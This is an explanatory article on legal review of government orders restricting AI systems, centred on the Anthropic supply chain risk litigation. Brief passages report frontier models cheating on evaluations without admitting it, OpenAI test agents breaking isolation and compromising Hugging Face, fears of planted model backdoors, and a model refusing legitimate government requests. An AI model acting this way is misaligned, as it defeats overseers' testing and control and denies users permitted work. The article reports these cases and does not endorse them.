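# How Government Orders to Restrict or Shut Down AI Systems Are Reviewed

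## What governments can order, and what makes an order reviewable

A restrictive order is a binding government decision that bans, limits, suspends, recalls or shuts down an AI system, or excludes its supplier from government business. The executive branch (a ministry, a regulator, a defence department) usually issues these orders, and some take effect within hours. The best-known check on them is judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, reasoned and supported by evidence. But courts often get involved late, and much of what holds officials accountable for an order happens before a judge sees it or after the lawsuit ends.

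*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies from several countries and found a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. No American law written specifically for AI lets an official halt a system that is already running. Federal officials who want to restrict a model have therefore used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, chiefly procurement and export control, and the checks on their orders are the ones that come with those powers.

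### Three forms of order

Exclusion from government purchasing is formally the narrowest kind of restriction. Officials stop buying a company's products and may tell contractors to stop using them on government work. In the United States, one way to do this is through a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The Department of War made one against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in February 2026. The developer is affected most, because it loses contracts and its private customers probably become nervous. Government staff and contractors have to switch tools, but the public can keep using the product as before.

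A licence requirement leaves the product lawful but forbids certain transactions unless the government approves them. The US Commerce Department can impose one on a single company through an is-informed letter, a private letter telling the company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. The seller loses those sales and the buyers lose the goods, but other customers need not be affected. It is harder to block only some users from a model offered over the internet. When Commerce barred foreigners from two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

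A direct order to suspend or shut down an AI system affects every user as soon as the developer complies. Some officials must go to a judge first and others need not, as Perez's older examples from industrial safety show. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. The European Union's Seveso directive on industrial accidents requires national authorities to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Vietnam's AI law lets state agencies require a developer to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

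An order's legal form does not reliably indicate its practical effect, as the June letter showed. This matters for review because the procedure an official has to follow usually depends on the form.

### One order, from signature to expiry

Suppose the head of an American safety agency orders a developer on a Friday afternoon to suspend a model by midnight. Outside testers have shown the agency how to bypass the model's safeguards and get working attack software. The developer has seen the same finding and considers it trivial. The agency is imaginary, but most of the checks on its order come from ordinary American administrative law.

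The order needs legal authority from a statute, or occasionally the Constitution, that permits this official to take this action against this company. Under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing boat owners had objected to paying for observers that a regulator made them carry, and the lower courts had deferred to the regulator. Six justices held that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. Courts may still learn from an agency's interpretation and give it respect, but it does not bind them.

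The change matters for AI because so many of the statutes predate the technology. For example, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it far from clear under the existing export regulations whether a foreigner who types a request into a model on an American server has received an "export". Before 2024, the Commerce Department's answer might have settled the question. Now a judge who reaches it has to find the best reading. But under *Loper Bright*, where the best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency, the court only sets the boundaries of that choice and checks for "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. A statute that lets an official act on finding a "risk to national security" leaves a judge rather little to interpret.

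The agency then gives the developer notice of what it has decided, or is about to decide, and on what ground. Written reasons also set out the facts the agency relied on and how they led to this order instead of a milder one. Orders can lack such reasons. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

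An agency's reasons are based on the administrative record, which is the set of documents it had before it when it decided. A court normally judges the decision on those documents. If an order rests on one test report and a phone call, the agency ordinarily cannot defend it with five better tests commissioned the following week.

Then there is the hearing, the developer's chance to answer. A prior hearing takes place before the order takes effect and a later hearing afterwards, and the difference can decide whether a company goes offline at all. The governing case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's Social Security disability payments without an evidentiary hearing first. The Constitution's guarantee of due process is flexible, the Court held, and a judge weighs three factors:

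- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the burden of the extra procedure.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies this to AI licensing. The private interest would probably be the commercial value of the restricted model, and courts are unlikely to recognise one in a model that does not exist yet. So a developer with a product on the market has a much better claim to a hearing than one waiting for approval to build. Governments can also affect their obligations by how they write licences. If a licence lapses unless the holder renews it on time, the government avoids creating an indefinite entitlement.

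On the Friday facts, the second factor looks strong for the developer, because a single disputed test carries an obvious risk of error and the developer's engineers might be able to rerun it in an afternoon. The third factor is strong for the agency if the attack software is as good as the testers think. The comparison with Mr Eldridge fits badly. A benefits recipient who won his later hearing received full back payment, which made the wait more tolerable, but winning later would not give a developer back the month in which its customers moved to a competitor.

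An administrative appeal is a request that the agency or a separate board reconsider the order before or instead of a lawsuit. It can be quick, and the people deciding it may understand the test results, but they may also work for the person who signed the order.

Lawsuits take months, so the developer's lawyers will ask almost at once for a stay, which pauses the order's effect while a court or agency decides the challenge. *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, lists the four factors a court considers: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without the stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opposing party. Even an applicant who faces irreparable injury has no right to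 a stay.

In many cases against an agency, the company will instead ask a trial court for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that forbids the government to enforce its decision. The test is nearly the same. Perez cites the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter*, which held that a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. The Friday developer can easily show harm, but it will find it much harder to show over a weekend that it is likely to win, since it may not have seen the agency's record. The judge also has to estimate the danger to the public without any technical staff.

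If the case reaches judgment, the court will usually apply the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review* section, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". It must also set aside action that violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory powers or skips a legally required procedure. The arbitrary-and-capricious test requires a reasoned link between the evidence and the outcome. A judge who finds that link upholds the order, even if they would have chosen differently.

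The standard of review is how closely a court examines an order, and it varies with the question. Courts decide questions of law afresh but defer more to the agency on facts and policy. On national security they often defer strongly, accepting the official's judgment unless it is clearly wrong. The Act provides no review where another statute rules it out or where the law commits the decision to the agency's discretion. A company in that position has to find another route, such as a constitutional claim.

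One drilling case shows that a court can use the test to block an overly broad order, but that the agency may then be able to issue a similar one. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a district court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order suspending all of a developer's models because one of them failed a test would be open to the same objection. After the ruling, the department withdrew its moratorium and issued a second one to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed because it read the injunction as covering only the first moratorium.

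If a developer wins, the court can cancel the order, send it back to the agency for better reasons, or forbid its enforcement. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide money damages. A developer that wins because the agency's reasoning was inadequate may receive the same order again with a longer explanation.

Two further checks need no lawsuit. An agency may have to report the order to the legislature, which can question the official, withhold money or rewrite the power. The order, or the power behind it, may also have a sunset, a date on which it lapses unless someone renews it, such as the Clean Air Act's sixty-day limit. A sunset makes the official justify continuing the order, instead of leaving the developer to persuade somebody to end it. Perez wants emergency AI orders to expire after a short period unless the agency makes a fresh showing of necessity. Perez also wants each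 order to name the conditions for switching the system back on and the person who certifies that the developer has met them, since a developer that has fully complied with an order to stop may otherwise not know how to get it lifted.

### Why AI strains these checks

Most of these rules assume that the agency knows roughly as much about the danger as the company does, or can find out. With AI, the developer usually learns of the danger first and knows the most about it. It designs the tests, interprets the results and influences what outsiders may examine, and its money and reputation depend on the findings. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where airlines have their own engineers and there is also an independent investigator. A hospital or bank that uses a model cannot inspect it, and regulators have only begun to build the capacity to evaluate one. A court reviewing the Friday order might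 therefore have only one outside test and the developer's rebuttal, with nobody neutral to say which is right. An independent technical assessment, done by someone other than the official and the company, would fill that gap, but none of the American rules described above requires one.

Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged doing so. Test results from such models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, for both the agency and the developer.

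Secrecy is an older problem that AI makes worse. The government may have good grounds for withholding facts, because publishing a working method for getting round a model's safeguards would give it to attackers, and an intelligence report may expose its source. Judges can sometimes read such material in private, but then the developer cannot respond to it, even though the developer is the party most likely to spot a technical mistake. Is-informed letters are private by design, and Just Security points out that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. They also leave other developers unsure whether their own models have the same flaw.

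The balancing tests in *Mathews* and *Nken* came from disputes over one man's benefits and one man's deportation, and they are harder to apply when an order affects many people. An order against a popular model can cut off millions of users in an evening, including programmers in the middle of a job and security teams using the model to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Those users take no part in the developer's hearing, but they may still end up in court. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in June that a startup called Legion LegalTech had sued over that month's letter to Anthropic.

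Speed is the main argument for letting agencies act first and justify their orders later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on their own through software tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In Perez's account no government order played any part, and it is hard to see how one could have, because an official would not have known whom to address. Even a very fast hearing would have come after the event.

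### Two ways to be wrong

Officials can err by restricting a system that was safe enough or by leaving a dangerous one running. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and a sudden stop can injure people.

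The harm from a mistaken restriction is fairly easy to see, at least for those who suffer it. During and after the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent and two drillers later went bankrupt, though that does not prove the moratorium was a mistake. In AI, the harm would include lost revenue, interrupted work and weaker defences, since a model that can find software flaws is useful to the people repairing them. Officials may also overreach under pressure. In July 2026, Lawfare described how some in the administration, after years of unrestricted releases, began to suggest requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do.

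Mistaken failures to act are harder to count. Perez tried to count them by using two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases, a way to stop the system was possible but missing, and in 506 of those, what was missing was legal authority rather than technology. The 506 figure depends heavily on a classification rule, which Perez discloses, that treats deepfakes and similar material as a legal gap. For physical harms and incidents involving AI agents, the gap was usually technical. Many of the harms were also small, so the fact that nobody stopped an incident does not by itself justify shutting the system down. A failure to act can be permanent, however. Lawfare warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing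 power run a copy, policymakers may have no way to fix things.

American courts review mistaken orders far more often than mistaken failures to issue one, because a company that loses its product has both a reason to sue and a decision to challenge. Under the U.S. Code, a court can also compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only where the law requires the agency to act. Emergency powers generally provide that an official "may" issue an order and seldom require one. An official who reads a test report and decides to do nothing will therefore probably never have to explain that decision to a judge, though legislators can still ask about it if they find out.

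## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in the San Francisco court

The lawsuit over the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic raised almost all of these checks before one judge. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have been designated a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Rita Lin heard the company's lawsuit in San Francisco and decided it in August without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Her 59-page decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), sets out a history that both sides largely accepted.

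### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used the model.

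In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

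On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told department officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay calling for red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. The only account of the meeting in evidence comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department,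 the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel a company essential to national security to provide its services. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is dangerous and use of the Act implies that it is indispensable.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

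### Two posts and a letter

At 3:47 on the Friday afternoon, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to strong-arm the department.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directing his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this barred a firm that cooks for an army base from using Claude to write its invoices.

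Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed on Saturday and the Treasury on Monday.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement statute, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. The designation excluded the company from supplying national security systems, effective immediately and with no end date. It allowed thirty days for an administrative appeal. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote that "we are very close here".

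### What § 3252 requires

Congress enacted § 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that the globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The secretary may exclude a risky source from these systems, but the provision does not empower him to exclude it from other agencies or to stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

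A contractor facing suspension or debarment, the usual ways of barring a company from government work, normally has a procedure in which to contest it. Section 3252 omits that procedure, presumably because Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind. Instead the secretary must take three steps before he acts:

1. He consults procurement officials and other relevant staff.
2. He finds in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no "less intrusive measures" could reasonably reduce the risk.
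3. He notifies the appropriate committees of Congress, explaining the risk, the milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

The department's own regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Hegseth had a joint recommendation, a written determination and letters to Congress, but the determination only repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures, and nothing in the administrative record discussed any. His six identical letters to the committees also left out any discussion of such measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He later declared that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI assessments, but he did not claim that anyone had amended the regulation.

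The government explicitly conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Lin also wrote in a heading that Hegseth and the department conceded procedural errors, but her text describes only an argument that any irregularities were harmless, which falls short of conceding them.

### From lawsuit to hearing

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that barred the agencies from carrying out either post or the designation while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the department to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by ordinary lawful means. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to block it. The government appealed on 2 April but never sought an emergency stay.

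The court acted quickly, in seventeen days, but the orders had already done damage. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders, and one partner had moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the orders, if left in place, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed to Anthropic's growth in the spring. Lin replied that the company's revenue under the injunction showed little about what would happen without one.

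At a hearing on 30 July, the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live for Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow's main point was that a buyer can take a rifle apart and check it against the specification, but cannot do that with a frontier model. He said the developer knows far more about the model than the customer does. The department also needs the newest versions, and each replacement gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. The department therefore has to trust the developer, and Harlow argued that it had specific reasons not to trust Anthropic.

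Anthropic had refused to permit all lawful uses. One of its executives had asked a contractor about the use of its technology in an ongoing military operation, and Harlow said the question worried the contractor. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier during an operation. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that Claude refused some of their legitimate requests because of a built-in safeguard. Harlow said the department feared the same thing would happen when the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake.

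On this view, Anthropic's public statements were evidence of what it might do, and a court should defer to the official who is accountable if the systems fail. The argument does not require anyone at Anthropic to be disloyal in the usual sense, because a company that sincerely believes some lawful operations are wrong has a motive to build that belief into its next model.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that opacity and privileged access are common to every frontier developer. He added that a saboteur would have promised the department whatever it wanted and then sabotaged the model, instead of publicly disputing two clauses.

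### Retaliation

Lin ruled on 27 August and began with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. If it shows all three, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

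The government argued that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been publicly debating how far the state should use AI for surveillance and killing. The government did not contest the second element. The evidence of motive was unusually direct because officials had put their reasons in writing. Hegseth complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown.

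The harder question was whether the department would have acted without the publicity. Its lawyers said that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without publicizing it. They also asked why Michael had kept negotiating after Anthropic's speech if the speech was the problem. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the product and cleared it for sensitive work, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She inferred that the government was trying to punish Anthropic publicly while it pursued a deal in private.

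Parts of this are open to argument. Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's statement of 26 February and tied it to the contract clause, which suggests that he was using the designation as leverage. Lin concluded that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic, based on a later court filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of the contract. But Hegseth had told the company roughly the opposite. Even if he was using the designation as leverage, that does not rebut the charge that the stated reason was false, because the department can hardly have believed that Anthropic was a saboteur if signing the contract would have removed the danger.

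The government also relied on *Pickering* (1968) and the cases that followed it, which give it more room to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a contracting party. Lin held that those cases did not apply because officials had gone well beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from the whole government and threatening its private customers. She added that the government would lose even under *Pickering*, since the orders were far broader than any risk of a poisoned model could justify. She accepted that judges owe deference on national security, but followed the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

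### Due process and the missing backdoor

A company can complain that it was denied a hearing only if it has an interest that the Constitution's due process clause protects. Lin found that Anthropic had one under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which requires both damage to reputation and the loss of a legal right or status. The government had in effect labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Lin drew on *Hesai*, which the federal appeals court in Washington had decided nine days earlier. In that case, a firm on the government's list of "Chinese military companies" had the same kind of interest.

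She then applied the *Mathews* balancing test. Most of her analysis concerned the risk of error, where the technical evidence mattered most. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation.

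Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector described in sworn statements how deployment works. Anthropic hands a model over to the department or its main contractor. After that, the model does not learn or drift, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. Anthropic also cannot patch the model as a software company would. It has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence against any of this. By the summer, its lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

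That left the possibility of a hidden flaw in a future model. Lin answered that the department tests each version on the tasks it has in mind and controls whether to install it, and that the government had submitted nothing to show that such testing would miss a planted vulnerability. The ruling is hard to fault on the evidence submitted, but the British finding that every frontier model tested tried to cheat in evaluations makes it less certain that testing would catch such a flaw. The government did not bring in an expert to explain what testing can detect when a model's maker wants to hide something, so the only detailed technical account before the judge came from two executives of Anthropic, which was suing.

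A short hearing beforehand would probably have corrected the main error, because Anthropic could have explained its lack of access in a letter. The government replied that the company could ask for reconsideration or sue afterwards. Lin held that a later hearing is enough only where there is real urgency, for example where terrorist suspects might move their money before officials can freeze it. The government had shown no such urgency. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months of continued use, which makes urgency even harder to believe, though any large organisation needs time to replace software. Secrecy does not explain the lack of advance notice either, since the government later filed the entire record on the public docket.

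Lin had a modest prior hearing in mind. Officials must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material they intend to rely on, and let it respond at least in writing. She also accepted that § 3252 designations will often be constitutional without a prior hearing, either because the target is a foreign entity without due process rights or because the danger is pressing. Her ruling protects a domestic company with substantial federal business when no one has shown an urgent need to act.

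### Was Anthropic a "supply chain risk"?

Lin first dealt with Hegseth's ban on contractors, which he had announced in a post. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts review final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The government argued that the post was not final action because Hegseth had no power to issue such a ban and so cannot have meant it. Lin pointed out that this argument would let officials escape review by grossly exceeding their powers. The post used the words "effective immediately" and "final", law firms had warned clients about it, and Hegseth had never withdrawn it. The department could also have enforced it quietly by not renewing contracts. Lin treated the post as final action, and the ban then failed because the government had conceded that no statute supported it.

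The formal designation raised a harder question of interpretation. Michael had reasoned that Anthropic sought an "operational veto" by insisting on its two limits, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open disputes over contract terms. The government's lawyers argued more carefully that the company's hostility and its questions about the operation suggested it might later turn to sabotage. Even with "maximum deference", Lin found no articulable basis for that inference. If distrust were enough, she wrote, the secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statutory limits on his power would have no effect.

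Opponents of the ruling think Lin applied the wrong standard. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the related Washington case, agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). But Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute thinks a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it, even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

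That is a serious argument about whom the military should buy from. A commander who depends on Claude has a problem if Anthropic objects to the next mission, even if Anthropic is honest about its objection. But the argument does not fit § 3252 well, because the statute's definition concerns an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system. The words "otherwise subvert" leave some room for a broader reading, though probably not enough to cover a restriction that the customer has known about for two years. Nobody disputed that the department could address the institute's concern by choosing a different vendor. The government's best reply was that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin found no mention of that worry in Michael's memorandum, and noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred firms.

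In July, Congress was also considering a defence bill that would have barred the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

The missing steps gave Lin a separate ground for her ruling. An agency's mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome. The government argued that this one was harmless because Hegseth was committed to his course and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin would not assume that either would have acted the same way after a proper assessment. Having to describe the milder options to six committees might have led Hegseth to see that one of them would work, the obvious one being to end the contract.

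### Arbitrary and capricious

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and she based much of her reasoning on the timing. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael produced the analysis on the next working day, and the formal determination followed a day later. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision, *Biden v. Texas*, to argue that an official may have a preference before the analysis begins. Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Every document supporting the designation was dated 2 or 3 March or came from the litigation, except a contractor's background report of 26 February, which she said contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

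The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in a second sworn declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. In its summer briefs, the government concentrated on "model poisoning". An agency may refine its reasoning, but here the government dropped the central danger it had alleged without changing the order. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

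Lin considered two pieces of evidence from outside the administrative record. She admitted Michael's "very close" email because judges may look beyond the record when there are signs of bad faith, and she considered one of Anthropic's technical statements as background. She wrote that she would have reached the same result without either. The government was in a poor position to object to later evidence, since it had itself added Michael's two declarations to the record.

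### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic won on some claims, but Lin rejected its argument that the President had no power at all to order every agency to stop using its products. Under Supreme Court precedent, an allegation that the President exceeded his statutory authority is not by itself a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing. It also had not shown that the President clearly lacked any background constitutional authority to give the order.

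The defeat did the company little harm, because Lin could still bar the agencies from carrying out the directive on the grounds that it was retaliatory and imposed without due process. It could matter more to the next company, which would have much less to argue if a President gave the same instruction in neutral language after a short notice period.

Anthropic also sued the agencies under a provision that forbids them to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that description for the Department of War and eight others, including the Treasury and the State Department, which had issued definite orders to stop using Claude. Five more agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, won on this claim because the record showed that they had taken only interim steps. A few agencies that had apparently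 done nothing, such as the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

### Remedy and appeal

The government asked Lin to leave the designation in force and send it back to the department so that officials could correct the reasoning. At the hearing, according to Parloff, Harlow said that the department would probably fix any procedural oversights and reach the same decision. The Washington appeals court had used this milder remedy in *Hesai* and in two earlier cases about terrorist designations. Lin distinguished those cases because their errors were only procedural, whereas Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition, so correcting the procedure could not make the order valid on the same facts.

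She declared the actions unlawful, cancelled the designation and the ban on contractors, and permanently barred the agencies from enforcing them or the President's directive. She refused to delay the injunction even for seven days, noting that the government had been subject to the March version for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

The ruling did not require anyone to buy Claude. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other suppliers. Harlow told the court that the department would finish the move by 30 September. The ruling mainly protected Anthropic's reputation, its civilian agency business and its dealings with contractors on unrelated work. That protection was incomplete because a parallel designation under a second statute stayed in force throughout, and the appeals court in Washington upheld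 it on 25 September.

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In April, at the government's request, the court paused the appeal until the Washington case is over. The government must then file a motion within 21 days on how it wants to proceed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear that case, and the request was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 21 days may therefore not have started.

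The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the Ninth Circuit appeal as ongoing in October and mentioned no separate appeal from the August judgment. The government ordinarily has sixty days to appeal a final judgment, so the deadline would have been 26 October, a week after the Clearinghouse last revised its summary. Whether the government met that deadline matters because an appeal of a temporary injunction usually becomes moot once a permanent one replaces it.

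## The same exclusion under a second statute in the Washington appeals court

Hegseth's determination of 3 March also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic could not contest that part of the determination in San Francisco, because the Act requires such disputes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The company therefore filed two cases on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic less than a month after Lin had ruled in its favor.

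### What § 4713 allows

The main power is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. It lets the head of any executive agency stop buying a supplier's information technology and bar contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work, whereas § 3252 covers national security systems.

The Act's definition of a supply chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously" add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do so to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or is used. Much of the disagreement between the two courts comes from differences in wording between this definition, in § 4713, and the equivalent passage in § 3252, which Just Security quotes. The § 3252 passage begins with "an adversary" instead of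 "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise subvert" instead of "otherwise manipulate".

In the ordinary procedure, the supplier gets a hearing on paper before anything happens to it:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after reviewing any available risk assessment.
2. The agency notifies the supplier and lets it respond.
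3. The agency head finds in writing that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and specifies the kinds of action the agency may take.

An agency head who finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action may "temporarily delay" the notice. The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the emergency. Hegseth used this urgent procedure.

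Anthropic was notified of the exclusion by email on 4 March. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, so its lawyers had to file the lawsuit and the request for a stay without having read the decision they were challenging. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

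### The refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked for an emergency stay on 11 March. Four weeks later Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused it in an unsigned order with no recorded dissent. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", declined to say who was likely to win, and decided the motion entirely on the balance of harms.

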